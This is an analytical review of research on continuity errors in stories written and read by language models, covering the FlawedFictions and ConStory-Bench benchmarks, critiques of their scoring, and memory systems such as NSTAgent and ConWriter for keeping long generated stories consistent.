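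An invented story about a ferryman's daughter shows how the researchers plant an error. Here φ is "Ines cannot swim".

| Act | Original | Rewritten so that Ines can swim |
|---|---|---|
| One | Ines cannot swim, so her father makes her wear a cork vest on the ferry. | Ines is the best swimmer in the village and wears no vest. |
| Two | That afternoon the ferry capsizes. The vest keeps her afloat until her brother throws her a rope. | That afternoon the ferry capsizes. She swims to the bank and throws her brother a rope. |
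| Three | She asks her brother to teach her to swim. | Her brother asks her to teach him to swim. |

The procedure has six steps:

1. A language model divides the story into three acts.
2. It lists the propositions in the first act and rates how much each matters to the later plot. The researchers keep those of medium importance, because negating a trivial one changes nothing and negating a central one ruins the story.
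3. GPT-4-turbo rewrites the whole story with the chosen proposition negated. This is a small event edit, because the vest, the rope and the final request all have to change with it.
4. The original first act is joined to the rewritten second and third acts. Ines now can't swim in the morning and swims to safety in the afternoon.
5. A filter removes stories with more than five changes or with an act that didn't change. GPT-4o then sees the changed lines and has to find a real contradiction in at least four of five attempts.
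6. At least three people check each remaining story, and a majority must agree that the error is real.

About 70 percent of the stories that reached the last step passed. The benchmark combines 207 of them with 207 unaltered stories, mostly fairy tales, myths and legends, averaging 731 words.

The rewriting in step 3 matters because negating a single sentence may not create a plot hole, or may leave the later acts in conflict with each other. When the rewrite succeeds, the later acts are consistent with each other and conflict only with the first act.

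### Finding the planted error

The first task is to decide whether a story has a continuity error. The second is to pick out the sentences that contain the error and the sentences they contradict. On the second task, a model gets credit for an altered story if it finds at least one correct sentence of each kind, and for an unaltered story if it reports no error. A model that always answers "no error" therefore scores about 50 percent on both tasks.

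The table gives results from 2025 for the standard stories and for a second set of 200 fairy tales averaging 2,703 words. "Located" is the share of altered stories in which the model found the planted error.

| Model | Standard: yes/no | Standard: location score | Standard: located | Long: yes/no | Long: location score | Long: located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no error" | 50 | 50 | 0 | 51 | 51 | 0 |
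| GPT-4o, written reasoning | 64 | 58 | 33 | 56 | 42 | 21 |
| o1, medium effort | 70 | 65 | 32 | 61 | 53 | 12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 67 | 64 | 56 | 35 | 33 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 73 | 66 | 72 | 54 | 37 | 46 |

Nine undergraduates majoring in English read 50 of the standard stories and scored 76 percent on the yes/no task and 68 percent on the location task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet roughly matched them but made different mistakes. People missed more of the errors but were right more often when they reported one. The models misread characters' motives, lost track of time or treated magic in a fairy tale as a contradiction.

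Models with similar location scores can differ widely in how many planted errors they locate. On the standard stories, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet score two points apart, but o1 located only half as many planted errors. Most of o1's score came from flagging no error in unaltered stories.

More reasoning didn't reliably help. Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its average from under 1,000 reasoning tokens to over 5,000, but its location score fell from 52 to 47 percent. Ahuja and colleagues observed that reasoning models often settled on a wrong suspicion and kept pursuing it. The number of sentence pairs that could conflict also grows with the square of a story's length, so a model can't check them all.

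On the long stories, the best model, o1, had a location score barely above that of always answering "no error". Length probably explains much of this low score, but the long and standard sets also differ in their sources and in who checked them. Comparing stories within the standard set avoids these differences. There, location scores were lower on longer stories for all 14 models tested, and significantly so for 13, though the correlations were only about −0.1 to −0.2 for most of them. The researchers did not test people on the long set.

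Some of the unaltered stories already had plot holes. People reviewed errors that models had reported in them and confirmed 8 of 37 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4 of 17 from o3-mini. Ahuja and colleagues removed the stories with confirmed errors before calculating the final scores.

They also tried another kind of error-free story, in which GPT-4o added context to explain the planted contradiction away. In the ferry story, the added context might be that Ines had secretly learned to swim and only pretended she couldn't. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse with these stories. The models may have detected the contradiction but not the explanation, though nobody checked that the added context resolved each error.

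### A high score without written reasoning

Newer results on the yes/no task are far higher. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on FlawedFictions, which raised its accuracy from 57 to 89 percent. With a penalty for long answers, a version that can replace written reasoning with internal vectors reached 93.6 percent, well above the human score, and its output averaged six tokens.

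This model probably didn't learn to find contradictions. Every altered story in the benchmark contains text by GPT-4-turbo, while the unaltered ones are entirely human-written, so a trained model could score well by recognizing GPT-4-turbo's style. The model also answers in six tokens, which leaves no reasoning to inspect. Gurung and colleagues didn't test whether it could locate the errors, and the scores are consistent with a test set of only 62 stories. A better test would use training data in which stories with and without errors both contain machine-written text. Ahuja and colleagues have released two such sets, though humans didn't check the error-free stories.

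A model could detect every contradiction in a text and still be unable to spread a change through it, because the edit requires rewriting everything that depends on the changed fact, not only noticing that two passages conflict.

### Plot holes in summaries and retellings

Ahuja and colleagues came closer to testing that when they had models summarize 200 fairy tales and rewrite 207 older stories to take place in the present day. They then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for continuity errors, with a second prompt to verify the ones it found.

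| Task | Human originals flagged | Lowest rate for a model | Highest rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 31% | 45% (GPT-4o) | – |
| Modern retelling | 14% | 27% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 53% (GPT-4o-mini) |

The table gives rates of detected errors, which include false alarms. The errors detected in the originals are probably mostly false alarms. Based on its published precision and recall, the detector wrongly flags about 31 percent of unaltered stories in the long set and 15 percent in the standard set, almost exactly the table's rates for the originals. The increases over the originals are more informative, especially for summaries, which are shorter and so should have had fewer false alarms.

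The summaries often left out an event that a later event depended on. In one tale, a dragon is in a year-long sleep until his brothers wake him, and he then chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku left out the waking, so its summary didn't explain how the sleeping dragon could chase the prince.

The errors in the retellings were more like a missed ripple effect. Moving a story to the present changes what its characters would find normal, but the models often kept the old reactions. For example, a horse could still talk to its owner in a modern city without surprising anyone. The detector may be too strict about such scenes, since some modern stories contain magic that nobody questions. In both tasks the model had a human-written plot to follow, whereas *Lost in Stories* (2026) looks for contradictions in long stories that models write themselves.

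## Contradictions in long stories written by models

A model writing a long story makes up most of the facts as it goes and must stay consistent with them for thousands of words. Many of these facts are also meant to change during the story. If a footballer plays for Inter Miami in chapter two and for Inter Milan in chapter nine, the story contradicts itself only if he never moved. *When Stories Evolve* (2026) therefore counts an inconsistency only if earlier text establishes or unavoidably implies a fact, later text conflicts with it about the same entity and time, and nothing in the story reconciles the two. Applying this test requires tracking what each event changes, as with an event edit.

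### ConStory-Bench and its checker

*Lost in Stories* introduced ConStory-Bench in March 2026, a benchmark of 2,000 prompts that each ask for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote each prompt from a story in one of seven public collections. Of these, 751 give only a minimal plot, 432 supply an opening to continue, 422 give an outline to expand, and 395 fix the beginning and the ending. One prompt asks for a story about a pizza shop manager in rural Alaska who runs into a moose on a late delivery.

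The benchmark sorts errors into five categories with nineteen subtypes:

| Category | Subtypes |
|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | Conflicting dates, conflicting durations, being in two places at once, effects without a cause, broken causal logic, abandoned plot elements |
| Characterization | Contradictory memories, knowledge a character can't have, fluctuating skills, forgotten abilities |
| World-building | Broken rules of the world, ignored social norms, shifting geography |
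| Factual details | Changed appearance, confused names, mismatched quantities |
| Narrative style | Confused perspective, inconsistent tone, shifts in style |

Some of these are not contradictions in the strict sense. An abandoned subplot, for instance, doesn't make any two statements in the story incompatible.

An automatic checker, also based on o4-mini, looks for the errors in four stages:

1. **Extract.** It goes through the story once for each category and copies out passages that might conflict with others.
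2. **Pair.** It compares these passages two at a time and labels each pair consistent or contradictory.
3. **Build an evidence chain.** For each contradiction, it records the reasoning, both quotations with their positions, and the type of error.
4. **Report.** It writes the results in a fixed format, so that a person can look up each passage.

Longer stories offer more chances for error, so the researchers divide the number of errors e by the story's length in words, w. The result is the consistency error density (CED), the number of errors per 10,000 words:

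CED = e / (w / 10,000)

A model's score is the average over its stories, and lower is better.

### How reliable the checker is

To test the checker, the researchers had a Qwen model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors. The checker found 550 of them, and 88 percent of the errors it reported were deliberate. It did worst on errors in narrative style, finding 35 percent of them. If it performed equally well on ordinary stories, the true number of errors would be about 1.6 times the number it reports.

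Two professional web novelists looked for the same errors and found far fewer. The paper gives their result as 171 errors in one place and an average of 138.5 in another. The researchers conclude that the checker is more reliable than human judgment. But the novelists earned one dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days, so they may have read too fast. The test also doesn't show whether people would agree with the errors the checker reports in ordinary stories.

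Two of the paper's examples of errors are doubtful. In one, John goes to the cinema and tells his colleagues about last night's film the next morning, which seems consistent. In another, a hospital patient's file and identity card show different names. This could be a mistake by the model or the deliberate start of a mystery, and the researchers acknowledge that the checker can't distinguish deliberate contradictions from mistakes.

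### Error rates by model

The table shows results for some of the models tested, all from 2025 or earlier. The last two columns give the error density for the two most common categories.

| Model | Average words | Errors per story | CED | Factual details | Timeline and plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 | 0.061 | 0.024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.16 | 0.305 | 0.132 | 0.108 |
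| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 | 0.224 | 0.128 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6,237 | 0.27 | 0.537 | 0.120 | 0.191 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 | 0.163 | 0.440 |
| Kimi K2 | 3,227 | 0.34 | 1.300 | 0.630 | 0.311 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.447 | 1.079 | 1.050 |

The checker found about one error per eleven GPT-5 stories. It found errors just as rarely in GPT-4o's stories, but these were so short that their error density was six times as high. Most models made the most errors in factual details, followed by timeline and plot. For most models, error density was highest on the prompts that gave only a minimal plot.

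Systems that write in several planned steps had no clear advantage. DOME, which keeps a knowledge graph of the story so far, had a CED of 1.033.

The researchers also found that two small Qwen models predicted the next token with less certainty in passages with errors, where the entropy of their predictions was 12 and 19 percent higher than in the stories as a whole. They suggest using higher entropy as an early warning of errors. But passages with errors are often about names, dates or numbers, which are hard to predict even when correct, so correct passages of the same kind would be a fairer baseline.

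### Where in the story the errors fall

For seven subtypes, the researchers measured how far into the story the original fact and the contradiction appear, as a percentage of its length:

| Subtype | Fact | Contradiction | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting dates | 22.6 | 48.9 | 29.7 |
| Mismatched quantities | 23.4 | 40.6 | 23.8 |
| Broken rules of the world | 23.7 | 39.4 | 23.4 |
| Shifting geography | 20.4 | 39.2 | 31.0 |
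| Contradictory memories | 21.8 | 38.2 | 25.4 |
| Confused names | 21.6 | 34.4 | 23.3 |
| Confused perspective | 13.7 | 12.2 | 4.7 |

Confused perspective is a local error, such as a slip from "I" to "he" within a scene. The other errors span about a quarter of the story or more, so a model has to track facts over thousands of words to avoid them.

According to the researchers, most contradictions fall between 40 and 60 percent of the way through a story, but the average position is in that range for only two of the seven subtypes. If each contradiction were a random pair of passages, the earlier passage would on average be a third of the way through and the later one two thirds. The reported contradictions come earlier than that. Models may make more mistakes early on, or the checker may be better at finding them there.

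The gaps also suggest that the checker sometimes mixes up the two passages. The researchers treat the earlier passage as the established fact. If the checker always did so, the average gap for geography would be 39.2 − 20.4 = 18.8 percent, but it is 31.0 percent.

### Why longer stories get lower scores

The formula for CED implies that e counts every error. But the released code counts only how many of the nineteen subtypes occur at least once, as Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, point out. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) describes the count in the same way. No story can therefore have an e above 19, which puts a ceiling on its score:

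highest possible CED = 19 / (w / 10,000) = 190,000 / w

The highest possible score is 190,000 / 8,000 = 23.75 for an 8,000-word story but only 1.9 for a 100,000-word story, however many contradictions the story contains.

The rule also distorts scores far below the ceiling. Suppose a model confuses one name and one date in every 10,000 words. A 10,000-word story then has two errors of two subtypes and scores 2. A 100,000-word story has twenty errors of the same two subtypes, so it scores 0.2. The rule probably made little difference to the original results, because all the models averaged less than one error per story.

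Counting every contradiction removes the ceiling, but scores still fall as stories get longer. Wan and Chen had a judge model read complete stories written for 20 prompts by an early version of their system:

| Story length | Contradictions reported | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Subtypes per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 words | 3.7 | 1.78 | 1.47 |
| 50,000 words | 6.8 | 1.32 | 0.87 |
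| 100,000 words | 9.3 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The longest stories had five times as much text as the shortest, but the judge reported only two and a half times as many contradictions. Wan and Chen think this is more likely because the judge can't list every contradiction in such a long text than because the longer stories were more consistent.

### Scoring only the last 10,000 words

To solve this, they have the judge read the whole story but report errors only from the end. They insert a marker about 10,000 words from the end, before the last few chapters. A contradiction counts only if its later passage comes after the marker, while the earlier passage can be anywhere before it. They then divide the number of errors by the length of the text after the marker. The judge thus reports on about the same amount of text however long the story is, but still has to check it against everything that came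 before.

To test the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Wan and Chen inserted 120 pairs of contradictory statements into stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words. The second statement was always in the window, and the first was up to about 101,000 words earlier. The judge reported all 120, though it put one in the wrong category. A weaker judge had found 93 percent of such contradictions in the shorter stories but only 53 percent in those of 50,000 words or more.

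The inserted statements were explicit and easy to notice, so this test doesn't show how well the judge finds subtle errors. Of 24 inserted pairs that did not contradict each other, the judge wrongly reported a quarter as the kind of contradiction being tested. The judge also reported each real contradiction under about four subtypes on average, so counts of individual errors are too high.

The window also prevents the method from measuring how consistent the middle of a long story is with its beginning. The method still counts one subtype of error, abandoned plot elements, across the whole story, but it calculates error density from the length of the window alone. In stories that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote with Wan and Chen's system, this subtype's share of the errors rose from 15 percent at 10,000 words to 26 percent at 100,000.

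### Recording the state after every chapter

Wan and Chen's system, NSTAgent, keeps a written record of the story, which they call the narrative state. It has three parts:

- Each character has an entry with their current location, goal, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition.
- A list of past events holds those that could matter later and that the outline does not already mention.
- A list of future requirements holds what the story still owes the reader, such as the answer to a mystery.

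The model first writes an outline, which then stays fixed. For each chapter, it receives the outline and the current state but none of the earlier text, though it can look up earlier chapters and correct mistakes in them. After finishing the chapter, it updates the state once, replacing the entries of characters who have changed, adding new events and requirements, and removing requirements the chapter has fulfilled.

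Wan and Chen compared NSTAgent with a system they call RollSum, which rewrites a summary of the story after every chapter. Both systems worked from the same outlines. The table shows contradictions per 10,000 words in the final window, averaged over 100 prompts, or 50 for the longest stories.

| Story length | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: RollSum | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: NSTAgent | GPT-5.6 Luna: RollSum | GPT-5.6 Luna: NSTAgent |
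|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 words | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 words | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 words | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

The advantage was largest at 100,000 words for both models. With GPT-5.6 Luna, there was no advantage at 10,000 words, where a summary can still include most of the important information. A 100,000-word story by DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost about the same with either system, $1.32 with NSTAgent and $1.39 with RollSum.

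RollSum's summaries failed because facts changed a little each time the model rewrote them. In one story, the plot is about a videotape that affects only people born after 1990, so characters keep checking birth dates. Dr. Vale says in chapter 13 that she was born in 1961, but a later summary gives "approximately 1963", and in chapter 38 her date of birth is 6 February 1963.

NSTAgent can preserve mistakes as reliably as correct facts. In a horror story, the model called a character Bishop Armitage in the opening chapter and Bishop Haldane four chapters later. It then recorded the name Haldane in the state and used it for the rest of the book. NSTAgent doesn't check new entries against earlier chapters unless the model searches those chapters, and GPT-5.6 Luna almost never did.

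Wan and Chen attribute the improvement mainly to the state, but the tools for reading, searching and correcting earlier chapters matter too. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 20,000 words, removing the state raised the density from 8.4 to 9.4, while removing those tools raised it to 9.8.

### Checking each scene before accepting it

*ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks the story while the model is writing it. Its static memory holds what should never change, such as the premise, the rules of the world and the characters' fixed attributes, and serves as a fixed basis for deductions throughout the story. Its dynamic memory holds events, the current state of characters and objects, their relationships, the timeline and unresolved plot threads.

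Before each scene, ConWriter writes three lists of constraints. In the invented story about a ferryman's daughter, the scene in which the ferry capsizes might have these:

| Constraint | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | Must be true before the scene | Ines cannot swim and is wearing her cork vest |
| Postcondition | Must be true after the scene | The ferry has sunk and Ines is on the bank |
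| Forbidden change | Must not happen in the scene | Ines swims to the bank |

ConWriter first checks the preconditions against its memory. The model then drafts the scene, and ConWriter checks the draft against all three lists and for more general errors, such as a change of style. If it finds a violation, the model rewrites only the sentences that caused it, and ConWriter checks the scene again. ConWriter adds the scene to the story and its memory only if the scene passes. If repeated repairs fail, it leaves the scene out, which could create a gap in the plot.

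A separate monitor estimates how uncertain the model was about each sentence, so that the system can check risky scenes more thoroughly. When token probabilities aren't available, the monitor relies on word variety and the amount of punctuation, which seem a poor substitute.

Li and colleagues tested ConWriter on 20 ConStory-Bench prompts, with minimum lengths of 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 words and o4-mini as the judge. These are the CED scores without and with ConWriter:

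| Model | 3,000 words | 6,000 words | 12,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.07 → 0.13 | 0.64 → 0.30 | 0.66 → 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.17 → 0.04 | 0.41 → 0.07 | 0.33 → 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0 → 0 | 0.25 → 0.05 | 0.08 → 0.03 |

These reductions represent very few errors. The scores and story lengths imply that DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from about sixteen errors to about eight across its twenty 12,000-word stories, and that GPT-5.4-nano's reported 59 percent reduction was from two errors to one. Longer stories also lower the error density. Qwen3.5-Plus went from about eight errors to about five, but its score halved because its stories were also a third longer with ConWriter.

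The checks use a lot of tokens. For continuation prompts, ConWriter used about three times as many tokens per story as direct writing with Qwen3.5-Plus, eight times as many with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and thirteen times as many with GPT-5.4-nano. It also didn't work reliably with GPT-5 beyond 3,000 words. When the checks found many violations, GPT-5 sometimes failed to fix them, or fixed them but missed the required length.

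ConWriter's scores can't be compared with NSTAgent's because the tests used different prompts, judges and instructions for the judge. Without either system, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a CED of 0.66 at 12,000 words in Li and colleagues' tests and 6.2 at 10,000 words in Wan and Chen's, even though both groups counted subtypes. *MUSE* (2026) uses another judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 38 of the prompts.

### A written record compared with an edit to the weights

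Neither group tested weight edits, so the comparison relies on how the methods work and on earlier results. Weight edits seem poorly suited to stories. Llama models edited with ROME or MEMIT often failed to carry a new fact over from one article to a related one, and a story contains far more interdependent facts.

Several edits to one subject also interfere with each other in MEMIT, whereas a character's entry in NSTAgent can hold any number of facts, and updating it doesn't change the other entries. However, the model rewrites the whole entry each time, so it could drop or change other facts within it.

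A written record, like a knowledge graph, doesn't update related facts when one fact changes, so a footballer's old league could stay in it after the model records his new club. But the model reads the record when it writes the next chapter, and models combine facts much better when those facts are in the prompt. ConWriter's postconditions also list the changes a scene must make, and its forbidden changes guard against side effects. A consequence missing from the list may still go unnoticed, as with ChainEdit's rules.

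A record can also keep an old fact next to the new one. NarraWorld, the system in *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*, stores when each fact was true and what each character believes. In its example, Leo leaves a key in a drawer, and Mara moves it into a hollow book while he is away. The record then shows that the key is in the book and that Leo still believes it is in the drawer, so he looks there first. An edit that only replaced the key's location would lose this difference. On 200 ConStory-Bench stories, NarraWorld had a CED of 0.185, compared with 0.385 for the best competing memory system.

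Unlike a weight edit, the record takes up space in every prompt. NSTAgent's state was about 18,500 words long at the end of one 110,700-word story. But a wrong entry, such as Bishop Haldane's name, is in plain text, so a person or a program could find it much more easily than a faulty weight edit and correct it.

These systems are designed for changes that happen as the story moves forward. If an author decides in chapter thirty that Ines could swim all along, the earlier chapters have to change too. NSTAgent allows the model only three corrections per chapter, each replacing one exact passage, and in the tests no model averaged more than 2.3 corrections per story.
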